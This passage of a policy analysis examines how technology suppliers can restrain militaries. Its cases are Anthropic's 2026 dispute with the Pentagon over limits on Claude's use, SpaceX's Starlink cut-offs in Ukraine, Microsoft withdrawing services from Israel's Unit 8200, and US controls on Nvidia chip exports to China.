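The government's case starts from democratic control. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over a software company. The Pentagon also has to plan operations around the tools it buys. An officer who doesn't know whether a supplier will object to a borderline request can't rely on its software in a crisis, even if the supplier never objects. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, defends this view in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. On 27 February, Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

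Anthropic's main argument is that its developers have tested Claude and think it is too unreliable to kill people without human supervision. Manufacturers normally tell customers what their products are unsafe for. The limits covered only two of a great many uses. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

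Anthropic's argument about reliability is strong because tests can check it, but it will weaken as models improve. Its argument about surveillance is that the law is inadequate, but in a democracy it is usually the legislature's job to fix that. The government was entitled to buy from someone else, as even Lin agreed. It had much less justification for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and its lawyers backed away from that ban in court, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

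The hardest cases are those that neither side foresaw when it signed the contract. Calling Anthropic during an operation is a poor way to resolve them. But under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret.

### What the Pentagon lost

The effect of a refusal on military capability is roughly what the customer loses multiplied by how long it takes to replace. Anthropic's refusal by itself took away very little, because the company was willing to keep supplying Claude for all but two uses, and the Pentagon had already been working under both limits. The Pentagon lost Claude for all other uses because it decided to exclude the company.

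That loss could have been serious, because defence contractors had built Claude into products and services they supplied to the government. But the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. Axios reported on 23 February, before the deadline, that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to classified use. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break on 27 February. Google followed in late April, so after two months the Pentagon had contracts with all three of Anthropic's main American competitors.

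Analysts can't use a new model as soon as a contract is signed, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers must first test and approve it. Contractors also had to rebuild tools that used Claude. Trade associations told Lin that partnerships had been frozen and "workflows thrown into disarray". The 180-day deadline is probably a better guide to how long replacing Claude takes than the date of a new contract, although officials may have chosen it without knowing much about how deeply contractors had built Claude into their systems.

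Claude also stayed in use after the break. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used it in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, hours after Trump's order. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and the administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The designation under the 2018 law remained. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon confirmed the designation in early June. How much it still used Claude by then is not publicly known.

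A rough estimate can measure the loss in months of Claude's classified work and use the 180 days as the time needed. The shares of work lost in the table are assumptions.

| Assumption | Share lost × months | Loss in months of Claude's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude stays until its replacements are ready | 0 × 6 | 0 |
| Replacements do 80 per cent of Claude's work during the transition | 0.2 × 6 | 1.2 |
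| Claude disappears at once and replacements take over at a steady pace | 0.5 × 6 | 3 |

The phase-out makes the case in the last row unlikely. The Pentagon therefore probably lost at most about a month of Claude's work, plus the cost of switching. Even three months would be a short delay for armed forces that adopt AI as slowly as Scharre describes.

The estimate assumes that the replacements catch up with Anthropic and stay level. If Anthropic builds something its competitors cannot match, the exclusion harms the Pentagon more for as long as the gap lasts. This may already have happened. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, deployed it soon afterwards. Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts this difficulty, since a government that punishes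 a supplier for disobedience may still need that supplier's skills.

There is little sign that the refusal kept the US military from doing anything. It may have influenced what other companies asked for, because Google's later contract mentions the same two uses, though it says only "should not". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The penalty has also shown other suppliers that a refusal can be expensive. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute.

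If all the leading companies had refused, the Pentagon would have had no comparable model to buy. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers were taking over Anthropic's work or negotiating to take part in that work.

### The ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic has otherwise been an unusually willing supporter of American policy towards China. It refused to sell in China, but until September 2025 Chinese companies could buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. That month it barred any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not sell, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models and serve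 China's armed forces. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. He has also called for tighter controls on chip exports.

Anthropic imposed this ban in line with its home state's policy, though no American law required it to. Gilpin would expect this of a company whose interests match its government's. The ban also removed a possible source of restraint, because Washington no longer has to worry about the company losing sales in China. The ban's effect on China's capability depends on what the barred companies could use instead, which includes Chinese models.

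Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials have defended Anthropic by citing its record. They told the D.C. Circuit that its position strengthens America's global lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In their view, the limits help the United States compete.

### Did foreign ties matter?

Anthropic's foreign customers, offices and investors explain very little of this dispute. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence. A company trying to protect its foreign sales would have objected to the surveillance of foreigners. No foreign government or customer is known to have pressed Anthropic to refuse.

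The government's motives, like Anthropic's, don't seem to have depended on foreign ties. Congress drafted the 2010 provision because it feared that a globalised technology industry would expose American systems to attack. Hegseth used it against an American company over the conditions in its contract. The California court found that, by August, trust was the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government still relied on. A purely national supplier with the same founders would probably have set the same limits and received the same designation.

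The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Sales outside the United States contributed to that total and may have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon, but a large American market would have given the company much the same independence.

China had no obvious reason to respond with restraint. The Pentagon had made no concession and was adding suppliers, so a Chinese planner following the dispute would have seen an American government determined to use AI without its suppliers' limits.

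## Firms that cut off a foreign military: Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel

SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket company, can switch off any Starlink terminal because terminals only work while connected to its satellites, whereas Anthropic could not switch off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Starlink carries video and commands for many of the drones in the Ukraine war. SpaceX also owns a leading AI developer, xAI, which it bought in February 2026.

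SpaceX can restrict Starlink by location, speed or terminal identity. Blocking an area cuts off everyone in it. A speed limit stops drones from using Starlink, but soldiers in trenches can still use it. Only a register of approved terminals can cut off one army without the other, and only if the enemy can't register its own.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

SpaceX sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on them. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore.

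Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. Isaacson corrected this around the time of publication. The Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Sevastopol, but it never had. They asked Musk to extend it, and he refused. The original claim still circulates, for example in *No connection*, an article by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile.

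Musk feared that sinking the fleet would provoke a Russian nuclear response and wrote that SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later said that American sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to extend coverage. If so, SpaceX held back partly because of its home country's law.

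Musk's refusal stopped one attack, which no protest at Google had done, but it only delayed Ukraine's campaign against the Russian fleet. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea and air drones on 29 October 2022, and later attacks drove much of the fleet to ports further east. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but Musk's fear that it might may still have been reasonable, since Russia's army was retreating in September 2022 and American officials were worried too.

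The reported outage near Kherson is more serious, because Ukrainian troops there already had service. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in autumn 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. They said Musk again feared nuclear retaliation if Ukraine did too well. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson in November 2022.

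### Russia's smuggled terminals

SpaceX has never sold Starlink in Russia. Russian buyers imported terminals through other countries and opened accounts in the names of front men. Russian forces were using the terminals for battlefield communications by the end of 2023, according to Khimich (2026) in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*. SpaceX could not simply block service along the front line, because Ukrainian troops were using Starlink in the same places.

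Late in 2025 Russian units began putting Starlink terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the effect on the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam that normally flew about 30 kilometres. With Starlink, operators could steer it by live video despite Ukrainian jamming, and in January 2026 Russian forces were hitting trucks on a main supply road up to 100 kilometres behind the front. A larger model, the BM-35, reportedly gained a range of up to 500 kilometres. One flew over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January.

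Starlink therefore reached hostile armies, and its worldwide consumer business made this possible. If a national supplier had sold terminals only to armed forces, smugglers would have had far fewer to buy. Khimich argues that a network open to civilians everywhere cannot reliably keep hostile armies off it.

### The cut-off of February 2026

At Ukraine's request, SpaceX began at the end of January to disconnect Starlink terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than about 90 kilometres an hour, after a drone reportedly guided by Starlink had hit a passenger train. That limit is slightly below the cruising speed of the Russian drones that carried the terminals, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*.

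On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a register of Starlink terminals. Soldiers enter their terminals through the army's battlefield software, while civilians use post offices and public service centres. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX disconnects every terminal in the country that is not on it. By 5 February Russian troops were reporting mass failures. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered their terminals in time.

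Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, said that after the cut-off Russian units had "lost all control" and assaults had stopped in many places, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A pro-Ukrainian partisan group said that confused Russian troops had killed twelve of their own men, a claim TWZ could not verify. Russia's deputy defence minister said that the cut-off had not affected drone operations. Russian war bloggers, who had little reason to favour Ukraine, dismissed his statement, and one wrote that control of the front had returned to its 2022 level.

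It is less clear how much the cut-off changed the fighting. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But The Insider puts the average for January and February at about 180, so the drop was from an unusually violent day to a roughly normal week. Ukrainian troops also made their fastest advance since 2023. One calculation from Institute for the Study of War data gives more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, while a more conservative estimate gives 49. NATO officials credited the cut-off, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to that part of the front.

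The evidence about long-range drones is stronger. Rubikon, the Russian drone unit that had filmed its strikes on the supply road, stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes after 4 February. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that the cut-off was already weakening attacks far behind the front but was unlikely to stop those closer to it. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, likewise expected slower communication and worse coordination, but no collapse of command. From 10 February, Russia's censors were also slowing Telegram, the messaging app its troops used to share coordinates, though the censors agreed to delay this in the war zone. Later communication problems are therefore harder to attribute to SpaceX alone.

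### How Russia adapted

Russian troops went back to radios and field telephones, and laid fibre-optic cable. They also tried the satellite service of the state gas company Gazprom, but its satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which makes the signal slow, and its large dishes revealed the locations of command posts. Drone units relied more on mesh networks, in which each drone relays the signal to the next, and other forces dropped more glide bombs.

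The Russians also tried to register their terminals fraudulently. Recruiters paid Ukrainians to register Russian terminals in their own names, and Ukrainian officials said that Russians had blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into doing the same. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers responded with fake registration services, which they said revealed the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and earned them almost $6,000. Khimich reports that a Russian agent was still found to have registered more than 1,000 terminals.

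A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute for Starlink. That is a long time in this war, and far longer than the Pentagon took to sign contracts with Anthropic's competitors. In February, Russia's digital minister promised that the country would start launching satellites for Rassvet, its own low-orbit network, within weeks, but a useful network needs hundreds of them.

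### The restrictions of October 2026

SpaceX had exempted Ukraine's own fast drones from the speed limit through special accounts linked to Starshield, the version of Starlink it sells to governments. On 14 October 2026 those accounts began to fail too. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) report cut-off speeds of about 60 to 160 kilometres an hour, depending on the day and the unit. Several Ukrainian operations failed as a result.

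Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). President Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high energy prices before the midterm elections, and was pressing Ukraine to stop them. American officials had also threatened to stop sharing intelligence on Russian missile launches. A senior official denied that Trump had asked for the restriction, and the White House did not answer when asked whether anyone else there had.

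If the White House did give the order, SpaceX's home state, the United States, used the company against a country it was helping to defend. A purely national supplier would have made no difference, because Washington could have used it in the same way, as it threatened to do with its own intelligence.

The restriction was a poor way to put pressure on Ukraine over refineries. Ukraine has no Starlink service inside Russia, so the limit could not affect strikes there, according to an Institute for the Study of War report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions won't affect Ukraine's ability to strike targets in Russia* (2026). It did hamper strikes in occupied territory and the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones. Two days after the restriction began, Militarnyi reported a drone attack on a Gazprom plant in western Siberia.

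Musk's account is hard to reconcile with a White House order. On 15 October he said the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. On 24 October he said Ukraine had broken the terms of the commercial service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that "that loophole was closed last week". *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Starlink is not intended for offensive or defensive weapons. But Ukraine had flown drones with Starlink for years, so SpaceX had either tolerated this or chosen not to check. Ukrainian officials dispute that Ukraine broke the terms.

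Zelensky said on 24 October that speeds were back to what Ukraine needed, but Beskrestnov said that the cap of 100 miles an hour remained. The restrictions had returned by 12 November, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reports that in early December Musk was still saying he had restricted only Starlink, while Ukraine said that SpaceX had cited a technical problem. The name of the service is also disputed. A Ukrainian diplomat said in November that the country's Starshield contract expires in 2027, but the US secretary of state said that Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026).

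Himes (2026), the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wrote to Musk to ask whether SpaceX had acted alone or on an official's orders. He wrote that the US government had bought the service, and that SpaceX had no right to change it unilaterally just because it used commercial satellites. He has threatened to withhold funds from other systems that SpaceX is building for the government. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Himes told the director of national intelligence that his committee could not fund systems the government "will not fully control". The D.C. Circuit had reasoned similarly when it treated Anthropic's power over its own model as a security risk.

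The confusion also makes the restriction a poor signal. Moscow learns much less about American resolve from a limit that may have come from a White House aide, a businessman or a software fault than from one it knows the president ordered. Russia offered nothing in return, and in December its jet-powered Shaheds were still outrunning interceptors held below the cap.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, and servers in Ireland held a smaller amount. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to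 prepare air strikes in Gaza.

Microsoft had announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the *Guardian* article, it hired a law firm to look again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had not read the customer's data. It relied on its own business records, which showed the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Like Anthropic, Microsoft learned of a possible breach from outside the company.

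The withdrawal was narrow, since the rest of the Israeli military remained a customer and Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for the country. It also came too late to keep the recordings from the unit, which had reportedly moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon may not be able to cut off service as Microsoft did, because the Nimbus contract reportedly bars it from doing so. An Israeli official said that losing Microsoft's services had done no operational damage.

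Employees had campaigned against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year under the name No Azure for Apartheid, and in August some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several protesters. The campaign had not ended any of these contracts before the *Guardian* published its story, so the reporting probably mattered more. But the protests made it harder for management to wait for attention to fade.

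The European data centres probably mattered too, because they put the recordings within reach of European data protection law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later asked Ireland's regulator to investigate, but no European government is known to have told Microsoft to cut the unit off. Microsoft's being a foreign company mattered most clearly because an Israeli cloud company, with Israeli staff and subject to Israeli orders, would have been very unlikely to cut off its own country's intelligence service during a war.

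Unit 8200 was using the recordings against Palestinians living under Israeli control, so the case has little direct bearing on competition between states, but it shows how quickly a military can replace a service that several companies sell.

### Can a supplier's off-switch restrain a state?

A firm can restrain a state by cutting off a service only if the state can't replace that service before it needs it. Losing Starlink would therefore constrain a military much more than losing cloud storage. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need about half a year to replace Starlink, while Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive in days.

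Musk's refusal over Crimea is the best argument for letting a private firm cut off a military. A company with no stake in the territory may take seriously a nuclear risk that a government fighting for survival is willing to run, and it can act at once. However, Musk made a judgement about nuclear strategy without access to a government's full intelligence or any duty to explain himself to voters. He had also spoken to Russia's ambassador about the danger. If a nuclear threat can persuade a supplier to cut off its customer, Russia has a reason to make more such threats.

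The February 2026 cut-off of Russia's access to Starlink helped Ukraine. It may have saved lives on the Ukrainian supply road, but it did not de-escalate the war, since Ukraine used the opportunity to attack. It also partly undid an advantage that SpaceX's own products had given Russia, so it left Ukraine no better off than if Russia had never obtained Starlink.

The threat of a cut-off could restrain a state even if the company never carried it out, but only if the state knew which actions would trigger it. Starlink's terms forbid use in weapons, but SpaceX allowed that use for years before somebody restricted it without warning. "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come," a Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi. A commander who can't predict which uses will be restricted can't avoid them, but he can look for other equipment.

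### The networks that governments are building

Europe had no replacement for Starlink ready in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026). The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites that will cost €10.6 billion and should enter full service around 2030. The French company Eutelsat already runs OneWeb, which has more than 600 satellites, but Starlink has at least 9,000. Germany announced in 2025 that it would spend €35 billion on military space by 2030.

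The European Commission proposed IRIS² a few days before Russia's invasion, when nobody had yet used Starlink in a major war, so Musk is not the sole cause of this spending. But his decisions have made it more urgent. *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) and *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) report a wider search for substitutes after the October restrictions. Farrell and Newman expected this reaction from allies of a state that exploits a hub.

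China is building two networks, Guowang and Qianfan, each planned to have more than 10,000 satellites. Each had a little over a hundred in orbit at the end of 2025. China founded the company behind Guowang in 2021, so this effort also began before the war, but Chinese military researchers have studied Starlink's role in Ukraine closely. In a 2022 paper, some of them called for ways to disable or destroy Starlink satellites if they threatened China. Starlink has therefore given China reasons to build a rival network and to develop weapons against Starlink itself, both of which add to the military build-up.

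Taiwan has the most to fear from a foreign firm that can cut off its service. In February 2023 ships cut both undersea cables to its Matsu islands, and residents had little internet access for weeks. Talks with SpaceX had already failed, because Taiwanese law requires a local majority owner and SpaceX wanted control. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also runs Tesla, which makes roughly half its cars in Shanghai. He said in 2022 that Beijing had sought assurances that he would not sell Starlink in China, and in 2023 he called Taiwan an integral part of China. There is no evidence that he has promised Beijing to deny Taiwan service in a war, but Taiwanese planners can't rule it out.

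Taiwan's main telecoms company signed an agreement with OneWeb in 2023, and Taiwan's space agency is developing its own broadband satellites. Until those are in orbit, the island will depend on a foreign company in a crisis, though one whose owners have less to lose in China.

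## Nvidia and TSMC: the chip trade with China

AI developers all over the world need Taiwan's factories. Nvidia designs most of their chips but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, and packages the chips with memory from other suppliers. Computer makers build the chips into servers and sell the servers to data centres, which may rent them out.

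The United States claims authority over advanced chips made with American software and machinery, even if the chips never enter the country. TSMC uses both, so the claim covers the chips it makes for Nvidia. Chinese companies are eager to buy those chips, so each American decision about chip exports has also determined how much of a very large market Nvidia may serve.

### Controls from 2022 and the chips that fitted them

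In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, on the grounds that China's armed forces could use them. The rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and were legal to sell to China. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed from the test, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800 too.

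The main measure since then has been total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. The 2023 rule set the main limit at 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. This matters more now that models reason at length before answering.

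The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, and the administration changed its mind in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, fairly describes the controls as growing since 2022 "in fits and starts".

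### The H200 deal

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 dates from 2023 and is one generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, but by the TPP measure it is more than six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one, subject to security conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump's decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang.

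The government's share rose to 25 per cent, which it collected as a tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips therefore had to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia paid the import duty, and then to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that grants licences, seems to have wanted the sales to go ahead. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

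On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export control law to publish the licence records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals covered six months. Chinese companies received far fewer chips than the US government approved.

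| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to send to China | 3.4 million |
| US government approved (Nvidia and AMD together) | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing's approval | about 600,000 H200s |
| Several large Chinese internet companies had each received | about 10,000 H200s |

The figures for requests and approvals come from Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and the other two figures are from Reuters reporting published by AsiaOne.

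In July Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs about $30,000, that is roughly 80,000 chips. At the same price, the stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sales to China or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

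### November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned in the second week of November. The press had reported a relationship between him and Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that authorities were investigating over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang later told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). An official told Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) that the Justice Department has no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

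Washington tightened its rules within days. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in another country instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H200s, a small number for a modern data centre. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

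The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation, and it suggests that the Commerce Department had lost control of chip policy.

On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

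Huang was back in charge 11 days after he resigned, with Trump's public support. Congress was less forgiving. Huang spent 12 hours with House members on 1 December, and Mast accused him of "willful blindness" to the security risks, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out what they would do:

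- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

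None of this was law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution points out in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find this one hard to veto because it pays for the war with Iran. H200 sales could still resume, since the bills allow case-by-case licences.

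### Should Nvidia sell to China?

Huang's main argument is that the United States benefits most when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform that millions of programmers know. Chinese developers who write for CUDA have a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but if they can't buy them, they will learn Huawei's software instead. Huawei would then have the customers and revenue to improve its chips, and could eventually sell them abroad. In April 2026 Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

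Under this argument, selling chips to China preserves American leverage, because Washington can threaten to cut Chinese companies off as long as they depend on Nvidia. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said more bluntly in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. But buyers will try to avoid dependence if they know it is the purpose of the sale. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting and that regulators then discouraged purchases of the H20.

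Huang's opponents also reply that Beijing intends to replace Nvidia whatever Washington allows. If so, sales don't preserve American leverage for long, and they give China computing power while it has too little of its own. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The 2026 approvals covered more than four times that number, although Huawei's output has probably grown since the estimate.

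Both sides could be right, since selling chips strengthens Chinese AI now and refusing to sell them strengthens Chinese chipmakers later. The officials Farrell described believed that a lead of a few years in AI would become permanent, and the choice depends on whether they were right.

### Military buyers and smugglers

Huang used to say confidently that China was not using American chips to train its weapons and that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's products there. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* shows that he was far less certain under questioning in December. There had been evidence against both claims for years. A 2022 CSET study identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. In January 2024, Reuters found tenders showing that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes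 had kept buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the export controls began.

The 2026 licences are weaker evidence of military use. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, along with two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. But it added some of these buyers only after they had their licences, and all four are mainly civilian businesses. A licence for Tencent doesn't show that the Chinese army would have used any of the chips, though nobody in Washington could have checked that it didn't.

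An army needs perhaps a few hundred chips to run a targeting model, and smugglers can supply that many in small batches. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, which is much harder to hide. Export controls are therefore better at slowing a country's AI industry than at keeping AI from its army, and they hurt the army mainly by leaving it with worse models.

The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. If the middle figure is roughly right, that is more chips than Nvidia sold legally in its last quarter of H200 sales. On the day Trump announced the H200 deal, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

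Huang admitted to senators that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He said this happens after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer makers, and said of the final users that "they're not my customers". That is true, but these indirect sales are also how chips escape control. Nvidia sells to companies in dozens of countries, and each resale makes the buyer harder to identify. Nvidia's response is Fleet Intelligence, software that helps verify a chip's identity and location. On 30 November the company said it would require foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to adopt the software. If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia will be monitoring its foreign customers on its government's behalf, so the effort to stop smuggling will make the company more of an instrument of the state.

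### Beijing's own restrictions

China began to reject Nvidia's products while American officials were still arguing over whether to allow their sale. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained "backdoors" that would let someone track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China, and in November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. American plans to track chips will make the regulator's suspicions look more reasonable.

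China's AI companies need more computing power than Chinese factories can supply, so Beijing did not ban the H200 outright. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number under individual licences in August 2026. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. China thus pushed much of its companies' computing into foreign data centres, and Washington restricted that arrangement three months later.

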